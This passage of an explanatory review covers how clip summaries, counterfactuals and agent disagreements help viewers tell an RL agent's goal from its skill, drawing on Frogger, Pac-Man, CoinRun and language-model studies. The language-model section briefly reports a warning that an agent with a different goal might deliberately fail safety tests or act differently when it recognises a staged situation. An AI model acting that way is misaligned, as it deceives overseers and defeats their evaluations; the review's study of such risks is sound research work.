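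They recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 77, after removing those who failed most of a quiz about the rules or rushed through the survey. Each participant saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. About 42 people saw each kind.

For each player, participants selected the regions of the screen where it normally spent more time and the regions where it needed more practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to get better.

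### What viewers learned from each kind

Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with the agents' real records using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The time column in this table is an average over the three agents. The other two columns show how well viewers judged how the agents differed in the level they could reach and in their need for help, which the researchers measured by lives lost.

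| Summary | Where agents spend time | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highs | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Lows | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain actions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain actions | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Common states | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Highs and lows | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
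| Common and rare | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Run from low to high | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Common moments gave viewers a good idea of where the optimised and fear-water agents spent their time (divergences of 0.03 and 0.07), but a much worse idea for the high-vision agent (0.55). They also led to the best judgements of which agents could reach advanced levels, but the worst judgements of which needed help. Viewers may have misjudged which agents needed help because a death takes only an instant, so clips centred on common states may leave out the mistakes that cause it.

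Adding rare moments largely fixed this problem. Viewers who saw two common and two rare clips judged both differences between agents well. They also gave nearly the right answers about where the optimised and high-vision agents needed practice, with divergences of 0.01 and 0.04. Rare clips alone badly misled viewers about which agents could reach advanced levels.

The single clip of a run from a low to a high was almost as useful as the mixture of common and rare clips for judging agents' relative ability. Viewers were also most confident after watching it. It was less useful for judging an agent's absolute ability, which is understandable because a run that ends at a high shows the agent succeeding but not how often it fails.

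Viewers were least confident after seeing the summary with one clip of each kind, even though it had six clips instead of four. They also misjudged which agents could reach advanced levels. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people and that the clips of rare and uncertain moments led them to underestimate the agents. Still, this summary had the second-lowest divergence on where agents spend their time, so the confusion was only partial.

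These numbers come without margins of error, so a difference between 0.02 and 0.06 may be due to chance. Large differences, such as the fall from 0.73 to 0.06 when rare moments were added to common ones, are more credible. They support Sequeira and Gervasio's main conclusion that no single kind of moment gives a correct picture of every agent.

All of the questions were about aptitude, so the study bears on goals only indirectly. Participants didn't have to work out what a player was trying to do, because the instructions had told them that the goal was to get frogs to the lilypads, and the first quiz question checked that they knew it.

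### The frog that wouldn't cross the river

Of the agents in the study, the fear-water agent comes closest to having the wrong goal. It could cross the road but wouldn't jump onto the logs, so it stayed around the road and the strip of grass beside the river until a car hit it or its moves ran out. Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers thought it needed about equal practice in every region, although its difficulty was getting onto the logs.

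The scoring of this question may understate how well the viewers did. The researchers took the number of deaths in each region as the right answer and left out lives lost by running out of moves. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly picked the river as its problem was scored as further from the right answer. We therefore can't tell from this agent's divergences, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, how many viewers found the fault.

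The scores for its overall ability have a different problem. To compare ratings with performance for each agent separately, Sequeira and Gervasio modelled both as bell curves and measured the Hellinger distance H between them, which also runs from 0 to 1. For curves with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂,

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The fear-water agent finished every test game on level 1 with all three lives gone, so its performance had no spread. As σ₂ shrinks towards zero, the square root does too, and H approaches 1 whatever the averages are. If the viewers' ratings had 5,000 times the spread of the agent's results, H would be 0.99 even if the two averages were identical.

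The reported distances for this agent were 0.98 or 0.99 for both questions and all 11 summaries. They probably reflect the agent's unvarying results and are weak evidence of whether viewers misjudged it. The relative comparisons in the table above use only averages, so they don't have this problem.

Even viewers who noticed that the frog avoided the river had no good way to report that the frog had the wrong goal. Participants knew what a Frogger player is supposed to want, and the survey offered them the options "needs more practice" and "needs help", so a frog that never jumps would naturally seem like an unskilled player.

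Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the fault to motivation, caused by a reward that didn't suit the task, but the reward may not be the whole explanation. The optimised agent completed 3.6 levels per game on average, which takes at least 7.2 lilypads, and drowned about 1.2 times. Under the fear-water agent's rewards, it would have gained 36,000 points from lilypads and lost 12,000 by drowning. This rough sum ignores discounting, but it suggests that crossing the river was still worthwhile for a frog that could jump well. The fear-water agent's low starting Q-values probably helped keep it from learning this. "Stay out of the water" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than it describes the reward that trained it.

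The local highs exposed this fault without any viewers. Sequeira and Gervasio compared each agent's highs with the designer's idea of success, a frog facing a lilypad. All the highs of the optimised and high-vision agents matched it, but none of the fear-water agent's three did. Its highest showed the frog at the left edge of the screen, with water ahead and a car behind. A developer could run the same check with only a list of intended goal states, without thinking of any rival goals. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not whether the frog preferred the grass, avoided the water or had never learned to use the logs.

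### Important and likely moments in Pac-Man

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked people more directly what agents were pursuing. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

- The *regular* agent's reward was the increase in the game score.
- The *power pill* agent earned a reward only for eating power pills.
- The *fear-ghosts* agent had the regular reward but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

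The game awards 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points for ghosts that the player eats in succession, so the regular reward strongly favours turning the ghosts blue with a power pill and chasing them.

The researchers compared summaries of important moments, chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with summaries of likely moments, drawn at random so that common states came up more often. Each summary had five clips. Half of the 133 participants also saw *saliency maps*, which highlighted in green the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's choice of action.

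Huber and colleagues redefined importance as the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, because the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary: this version of the game has nine joystick moves, and the agents had hardly tried some of them. However, "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so the gap between the top two moves can be close to zero even when all the others would be fatal.

In the strategy task, participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as power pills, ghosts or cherries. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for others. In the comparison task, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them, with the game score deciding who was right. The table gives the average total score for picking objects and the share of correct comparisons,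 where guessing would give 50%:

| Summary | Strategy: score for objects | Comparison: correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Likely moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Likely moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Important moments helped people understand the agents' strategies, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). Participants who saw important moments also named the agent's specific goal more often, both when they picked objects and when they described the strategy in their own words. The number who named the goal is better evidence about goals than the object score, which also gave points for picking Pac-Man because the agents' decisions depended on what was around it. Huber and colleagues chart this number but don't report a significance test for it.

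Important moments helped viewers compare agents significantly better than likely moments did, but only without saliency maps (p = 0.014). With maps, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The comparison task also measured something different from the strategy task. The power pill agent had no reason to maximise the game score, so a viewer could understand exactly what it was trying to do and still have to work out how many points this would earn.

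Saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. There were weak signs that they helped people compare agents when the clips showed likely moments (p = 0.062) and describe strategies when the clips showed important ones (p = 0.088). They mainly helped viewers notice that the agents paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. An agent can attend to one thing while pursuing another, and Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of clips does more than the maps to reveal an agent's goals, and that the maps show what information it uses.

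Important moments are more likely to reveal an agent's goal when agents with different goals have different things at stake. In the example of the two cars, both had the same large gap in Q-values when a child ran into the road, and their summaries contained nothing but emergency stops. In Pac-Man, where important moments succeeded, agents were rewarded for different objects, so the largest gaps probably arose in different places for different agents. The power pill agent's next move, for example, matters most when it affects whether the agent reaches a power pill, and a clip of that moment shows the pill.

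The study covers one game and three agents whose goals viewers could express by naming an object. Recognising that a car gives slightly more weight to distance than to time is harder than that. Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet be certain how an agent reasons, so they used differences in reward as a stand-in for the right answer.

### When common moments reveal a goal

The power pill agent shows why common moments can mislead. It earned no reward for ordinary pills but ate them anyway, because they lie along the corridors and Pac-Man has to eat at least one just before each power pill. A viewer who saw only typical moments could easily conclude that the agent was trying to collect ordinary pills.

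In some tasks, though, an agent spends much of its time doing what its reward favours. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) compares ways to choose which states come with reward information when an agent can't be given it for all of them. In Breakout, a game where the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in the air, the most visited states contained more reward than states chosen evenly, because the paddle was often lined up with the ball. Clips of these common states would show a viewer what the agent was trying to do.

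The same paper describes a task in which an agent walks near a cliff and receives a large penalty for falling. The best states to choose included some beside the cliff, off the agent's usual path. The penalty shapes the whole route, but a viewer who saw only the route might think the agent liked walking that way. The fear-water frog's penalty was similarly hard to see, because the frog never drowned in a test game.

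A common moment is good evidence of a goal if the agent could easily have done something else and an agent with another goal would have done so. A cleaning robot that can go anywhere in the house but keeps returning to a clean patch of floor beneath a window probably has some reason to be there. A frog crossing the road is much weaker evidence of its goal, since it has to cross whether it wants to reach a lilypad, a log or the strip of grass.

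Time spent in one place can also reflect how skilled an agent is or how far it can see. The high-vision frog spent longer on the road than the optimised one because it reacted to distant cars. A viewer might reasonably have concluded that it valued safety over speed, although both agents had the same rewards.

Someone with room for five clips and no candidate goals could start with two common moments, two rare ones and a run from a low to a high. The Frogger results support both the mixture and the run as ways to judge ability, but neither study tested this combination or whether it reveals goals. It would be safest to use these clips to list candidate goals, and then to search the recordings for moments where those goals would lead to different behaviour. For a frog that always stops at the river, the list might include staying dry and staying on the grass. The next clip to look for would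 show an empty road behind the frog, so that it could leave the grass safely without getting wet.

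## Separating a different goal from a lack of skill

A clip shows a car changing lanes and ending up two metres in front of another vehicle. The car may value saving time over keeping its distance, or it may have seen the other vehicle too late to leave more room. If the problem is late detection, the car will leave more room when the other vehicle is in plain view, and will cut in again the next time a lorry blocks its view. If it values saving time more, it will cut in just as closely even with a clear view.

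Huang and colleagues assume that the car drives optimally for its goal, so a viewer only has to work out what the goal is. Without that assumption, the viewer has to work out both what the agent is pursuing and how good it is at pursuing it from the same behaviour.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can separate a different goal from a lack of skill. They study how a machine could infer what people want, but the proof applies to any policy. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. It covers foresight, bias and error, and for a car it would include poor eyesight. A planner p and reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

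They give the observer every advantage by assuming that she already knows what the agent would do in every state. Even so, every possible reward function is compatible with the policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Three compatible pairs are especially simple:

- An indifferent planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent has no goal.
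- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else. The agent is perfectly rational, and its goal is to do exactly what it does.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The agent gets everything wrong.

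Sensible explanations have opposites too. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A skilled car that values time acts the same in every state as a car that values being late but always picks the worst action for that goal. No choice of clips could therefore tell the two cars apart.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. Given the shortest program for a compatible pair, one more line of code can apply the planner to the reward to produce the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. The programs for those pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest. Putting a minus sign in front of both the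 planner and the reward in a sensible pair also adds very little code, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

They also argue that a realistic account of a human is longer than these odd accounts, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. This claim is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. The conjecture may not hold for a simple artificial agent with a short reward function and a standard way of planning. The sensible explanation of such an agent could be as short as any other, but the opposite explanation would still be almost as short.

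### Assumptions about skill

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions that can't come from observation. They think people already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, nobody watching the car would think it was trying to be late.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he has that hand. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, although they involve opposite goals and opposite beliefs about Bob's cards. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could tell which result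 she wanted by watching what she did when she knew Bob's hand. Her choice would then show her preference, as long as we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows such assumptions at work. They wrote scripts for four kinds of movement on a grid of 20 by 20 squares and compared two explanations of each. In one, something is heading for a particular square, with some random moves. In the other, it follows a fixed rule that depends only on what is directly in front of it. Lower numbers in the table mean a better fit:

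| Scripted movement | Misfit, heading for a square | Misfit, following a fixed rule | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

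The method correctly attributes a goal to the movement directed at the wrong goal and none to the unskilled movement. This works because the researchers allowed only goals of the form "reach this square" and assumed fairly direct routes. They acknowledge that in large environments a useful set of possible goals is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

### Making the task easier without changing the goal

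The observer of the car can do something similar to showing Alice the cards. Suppose the observer thinks two explanations are equally likely: the car puts time first and sees well, or it puts distance first and sees late. In fog, the car would cut in closely 80% of the time under the first explanation and 70% under the second. In clear weather, the figures would be 80% and 10%.

If she sees the car cut in closely in fog, the probability that it puts time first rises only from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. The same manoeuvre in clear weather would raise it to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. A passenger who wants to know the car's goal should therefore see it in conditions where even a clumsy car could leave room if its goal required that. Examples in fog are better for an operator who wants to know where the car will fail.

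The easier situation must keep the same trade-off. Slower traffic would make a gap easier to judge, but it would also change how much time the car saves by cutting in. Painting the other vehicle a brighter colour would be a better test. Knowing what makes the task difficult for the agent also helps, because fog may make little difference to a car that relies on radar.

This kind of test still assumes that the agent pursues its goal better when the task is easier. The car that tries to be late and always fails would cut in closely in any weather. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that if an agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments can distinguish between rewards that lead to different behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

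### When two goals fit every usual run

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation a skilled agent normally meets, making the task easier won't show which goal it has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity* and shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The standard example is CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the agents ran past it.

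Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted how often the agent got the moved coin. It did so in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple program that ignored the coin and only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

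Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline: how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents touched the coin somewhat more often than that, even when it had been at the end of every training level. The coin may have had some influence on them, although they usually ran past it.

On the training levels, the best way to reach the coin is also the best way to reach the right-hand end, so no clip can make one goal seem more likely than the other to a viewer who didn't already think so. A viewer who starts out nine times as confident in "get the coin" as in "move right" will still be nine times as confident however many clips they watch. Many viewers probably would favour the coin at first, since a coin in a video game looks like something to collect. Choosing the most important, rarest or most varied moments can't help, because these methods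 all select from the same recordings.

Moving the coin isn't always enough, because the agent still collects it in 59% of randomly chosen test levels. If an agent that pursued the coin would get it 95% of the time, a clip of the agent collecting it would multiply the odds in favour of "get the coin" by 0.95/0.59, or about 1.6, which is evidence for the wrong goal. A clip of the agent missing it would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.41, or about 0.12. It would be better to put the coin on a side platform that the agent could easily reach but has no reason to cross on its way to the right.

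A small amount of variety in training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to learn the right goal when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, which can give the agent plenty of evidence about the right goal, while a person watching five random clips will probably see none of those levels.

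### Separating things that usually occur together

A revealing situation can be designed by separating features that always occur together in the usual runs. In another of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Recordings from training could not have shown that the agent was following colour rather than shape.

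Another experiment distinguished the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests with them. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It was still good at finding keys, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the delay.

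A third test raises a problem for methods that choose clips using the agent's own value estimates. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and its highest values came when the agent was touching the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who picked the states with the highest estimated value would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, a goal that matched neither its behaviour nor its designers' intent.

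All these tests relied on someone already suspecting which goals to separate. A developer who has no such suspicion could use the method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training, which searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short. In almost every case they tested, this search picked levels that separated the intended goal from the unintended one more often than random selection did. But agents also fall short on levels that are too hard for them, so the developer would still have to check that the agent was acting skilfully before presenting its behaviour on such a level as evidence of its goal.

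Armstrong and colleagues used pictures to let a person choose between goals. Their algorithm, a proprietary product that the paper promotes, examined 50 levels with moved coins but received no rewards there. It produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person could then look at one typical high-scoring image for each and pick the intended reward. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards without human help. The method was meant to correct the agent, but a viewer who wants to know what an agent is pursuing also needs to see the cases where the remaining possible goals differ.

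### Steering the agent into unfamiliar states

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, create new situations without first listing the possible goals. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Hand control to a second policy, which takes the agent somewhere it rarely or never goes.
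3. Return control to the agent and record what it does from there.
4. Show people these recordings.

The second policy gets to the new state through ordinary moves, so the state must be reachable. If the researchers placed the agent in random states instead, some of those states might be impossible. The experiments used a hand-written second policy that could reach every part of the environment equally often, so the results don't show how well a learned second policy would work.

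The environment had four connected rooms. In the first task, the agent had trained from the top-left room and usually failed when it started in a different one. Participants watched ten clips, then picked which of three videos showed the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room. The other two videos showed a policy that always succeeded there and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from each of the four rooms.

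| Clips that participants saw | Picked the right behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random usual runs | 4% | 63% |
| Usual runs with critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% |

The differences in the second task were not statistically significant. In the first, participants who saw unfamiliar states did significantly better than the others, but each group had only ten people, and guessing would give 33%. The clips of unfamiliar states seem to have stopped people from being misled without teaching them much. The 4% score is more striking, because people who had learned nothing would have scored far higher. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere, and clips of usual runs encourage that mistake.

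The results for the second task look even weaker when compared with always predicting failure. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, that strategy would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

The study asked people to predict behaviour and success, not to name a goal. An agent that fails in an unfamiliar room may be unable to find its way. A viewer can learn about its goal from such a clip only if the agent does something skilful there, as the CoinRun agent did when it avoided the obstacles and ran past the coin.

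Steering alone wouldn't have revealed the CoinRun agent's goal, because the coin was beside the end wall in every training level, so somebody had to edit the levels. Frost and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help with states that the agent can't reach in its training environment, or when the rules of movement change everywhere. They expect it to work if the change is local, or if the agent perceives the new environment much as it perceived the old one.

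### Comparing what the agent did with an alternative

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. In their example, a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, so a viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

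Such pairs could help with the car that cuts in closely, because the viewer no longer has to infer the reward from behaviour that may be clumsy. If the close manoeuvre earned 4 and leaving room would have earned 2, the reward function favours cutting in. If the numbers were reversed, the car did badly by the standard it was trained on, which suggests poor perception or control.

To find useful pairs, Wehner and colleagues score each one on six criteria and combine the scores in a weighted sum. A pair scores higher if the two rewards differ greatly, the trajectories are similar, the trajectories are short, the policy strongly favours some actions in the starting state, and the pair adds something to the earlier ones. The sixth criterion, *realisticness*, is higher when the alternative earns more than the original. They reason that an agent trained on this reward would be more likely to produce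 such an alternative.

They compared two ways of generating the alternative. One deviates from the agent's path for three steps and then lets the agent continue. The other searches through many possible sequences of actions, which takes almost three times as long but finds pairs with higher scores. The test environment was a grid representing a burning building, where the agent rescues seven people and reduces the fire. The reward function had been learned from 1,000 demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, so it was unclear what it rewarded.

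Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a neural network, not on people. They trained it on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object, and checked how well it predicted the rewards of new trajectories. It learned most from the pairs that the search had found and least from random ones, but its predictions never correlated above 0.60 with the true rewards. The pairs contained usable information about the reward function, but a person can't weigh 46 features at once, and the researchers say that people may need different criteria. They tested only one reward function in one environment.

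The search also produced short trajectories, averaging less than three steps. In driving, a pair this short might make a deliberate choice to cut in look like a mistake, because cutting in brings the car too close to another vehicle immediately but only saves time later.

The method's bigger limitation is that it explains the reward function, which may not be what the agent has learned to pursue. In CoinRun, a pair of trajectories with their rewards would correctly show that only the coin earns reward. But a viewer who took this as an explanation of the agent would expect it to stop for the coin, even if it had learned a different goal.

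### The risk of showing situations that never occur

Created situations can give a false picture of ordinary behaviour. If four out of five clips show a car that somebody has steered onto the wrong side of the road, passengers may conclude that it often ends up there. Frost and colleagues make sure that a state is reachable, but the agent might still never enter it by itself. They suggest favouring states likely to arise after training, or staying within a certain distance of familiar ones, when people know enough to do so. Wehner and colleagues' realisticness doesn't address this problem, because it depends only on how much reward the alternative earns.

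The agent is also more likely to act clumsily in unfamiliar states, so viewers may still be unable to tell whether it has a different goal or lacks skill. A good compromise is to change one thing and keep everything else the same, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. The obstacles were the same as in training, so viewers could see that the agent still knew how to deal with them. It would also help to tell viewers which clips are staged and to show each staged clip next to the usual run it alters.

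### Language-model agents

A language model that works as an agent receives its goal in words, so its developers know what it is supposed to pursue. When it does badly, they face the same question as the passenger in the car. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, answer it by testing the model's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as

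(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

A goal-directedness score of 1 means the model does everything it can towards the given goal, even if the result is poor. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements contain random errors. The researchers first ask it just to estimate one block's height, and use its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's real ones 17 cm, its score would be 2/3.

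The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models, all of which are now old. Each score measures how fully a model pursues the goal it was given, with 1 meaning fully. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. A pair of clips could show a model measuring a block repeatedly when that is its whole task, but only once or twice when it has a tower to build. The clips would show that the model can measure carefully but doesn't when building. They wouldn't show why, and a low score doesn't identify another goal that the model is pursuing.

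Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to testing for a different goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to reach a target on grids with walls. It chose good moves less often as the grids got larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. Its errors therefore seemed to depend on difficulty rather than on a preference for, say, the top-right corner.

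The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still reached the target in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. The model was evidently able to do the task, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the detours. But its instructions described what keys were for, so it may have treated the key as part of the task rather than as a goal in itself.

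In another grid, two equally short paths led to the target, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is a good design for a clip about goals because, since the paths are equally short, the choice between them can show a preference for something other than the stated goal. A single run would prove little, since a model that chose at random would take the key half the time. The model may also favour one side of the grid whether or not the key is there, so a viewer should also see what it does on the same grid without the key.

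Neither study showed its runs to human viewers. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with a different goal might behave as its developers want, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves its purpose. An agent that can recognise a staged situation could then act differently in it and hide the goal that the clips were meant to reveal.

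## Adding comparisons, reward breakdowns and written descriptions

A clip of a car merging behind a lorry doesn't show what another car would have done there, or what reward this one expected. A summary can also include a second agent for comparison, a breakdown of the first agent's expected reward, or a written description of its behaviour. Each addition takes up some of the viewer's time, and some require more than recordings of the agent.

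### Finding states where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so two good cars can end up with the same five emergency stops. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir run two agents together and look for states in which they choose different actions. One agent is the leader and the other the disagreer:

1. The leader acts normally in simulation. In each state, the algorithm also checks what the disagreer would do.
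2. If the two actions differ, the disagreer acts on its own for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it goes.
3. The disagreer returns to the state where they parted and follows the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After all the simulations, the algorithm scores the disagreements and keeps the highest-scoring ones, leaving out pairs of trajectories that largely repeat others.

The viewer then sees what both agents did from the same starting point.

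To score a disagreement, Amitai and Amir first put the two agents on a common scale by dividing each agent's Q-values by the largest absolute Q-value it has anywhere. Let V_L(s) and V_D(s) be the leader's and the disagreer's highest rescaled Q-values in state s. If the leader ends up in state x and the disagreer in state y, the score is

| [V_L(x) + V_D(x)] − [V_L(y) + V_D(y)] |.

The rule compares the final states because two agents can disagree strongly about one move and still reach the same place a few steps later.

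Adding the two agents' values makes the rule better at finding differences in skill than differences in goals. Suppose an aggressive car ends up ahead of a lorry and a defensive one ends up behind it. The aggressive car values being ahead at 0.9 and being behind at 0.5, and the defensive car does the reverse. The two cars' values add up to 1.4 for each final state, so the disagreement scores 0, even though it shows how their goals differ. Suppose instead that a clumsy car drifts onto the hard shoulder while a skilled one stays in its lane. If both cars value the lane at 0.9 and the hard shoulder at 0.3, the disagreement scores 1.2.

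Amitai and Amir also describe a rule that scores the first move. It divides each action's Q-value by the total for all actions, then adds up how much each agent favours its own choice over the other's. If the aggressive and defensive cars have only two actions, and each car values its own choice at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5, each favours its own by 0.286 and the disagreement scores 0.57. This rule suits a summary of goals better, but it can pick disagreements that soon stop mattering, and the division can give meaningless results when some Q-values are negative.

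### What viewers learned from disagreements

The first experiment used three Frogger agents. The best averaged 110,000 points, one with half the training averaged 50,000, and one with more limited vision averaged 55,000. Each of the 74 participants saw either disagreement summaries or HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and chose the better player from each pair. Those who saw disagreement summaries chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs. Some participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

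The second experiment came closer to testing whether viewers could recognise goals. It used simulated motorway driving and three cars with different rewards, all of which also included a reward for avoiding collisions:

- The first car's reward favoured speed and a large gap to the vehicle in front.
- The second car's reward favoured distance from all nearby vehicles.
- The third car's reward favoured speed and the right-hand lane.

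The 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and judged which car in a pair showed a particular trait more strongly.

Disagreement summaries did significantly better when participants compared the second and third cars (p = 0.014). But Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to chance, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the second car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. When participants compared the first and third cars, disagreement summaries did worse on one question, though not significantly. In those clips, the first car had an empty lane and drove faster than the third, so it seemed to give less weight to keeping its distance. A situation in which two cars act differently can therefore still give the wrong impression of their goals.

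Participants had no clear preference for either kind of summary. The Frogger result is good evidence that disagreements help people compare skill, but the motorway result is only weak evidence that they help people recognise goals.

### When a disagreement reflects goals

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They keep a disagreement as evidence of different preferences only if it passes three tests:

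- Both agents are confident in their chosen actions.
- Both agents value the state where they part about equally.
- After a fixed number of steps, each agent values the state it has reached about as highly as the other agent values its own.

Suppose the aggressive and defensive cars both start from a state they value at 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The aggressive car ends up ahead of the lorry, the defensive car ends up behind it, and each values its own position at 0.8. Both have done well by their own standards, so the disagreement probably reflects different goals. If one car had ended up in a position it valued at only 0.3, a lack of skill would be a better explanation. Gajcin and colleagues suggest allowing a difference of at most 0.1 in the second and third tests.

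The first test averages the two agents' confidence, and the suggested threshold is between 0.8 and 1. An agent's confidence is e^Q for its chosen action divided by the sum of e^Q over all its available actions, where Q is the value the agent gives an action. If an agent has two actions worth 2 and 1, its confidence in the better one is 0.73, which is below the suggested range. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the actions worth 20 and 10 and raises the confidence to 0.99995, although the agent's goal and behaviour haven't changed. Anyone using this test therefore has to choose a sensible scale for the rewards first.

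The tests also rely on the agents' own estimates. An unskilled car that overestimates how well it will do could pass all three, and its mistake would look like a preference. Checking how much reward each car went on to collect makes the third test more reliable.

Gajcin and colleagues use the remaining disagreements to write explanations. They compare features of the final states, such as speed, and report those that differ significantly between the agents. A video summary could instead show the disagreements themselves, so that viewers would see the circumstances as well as the result.

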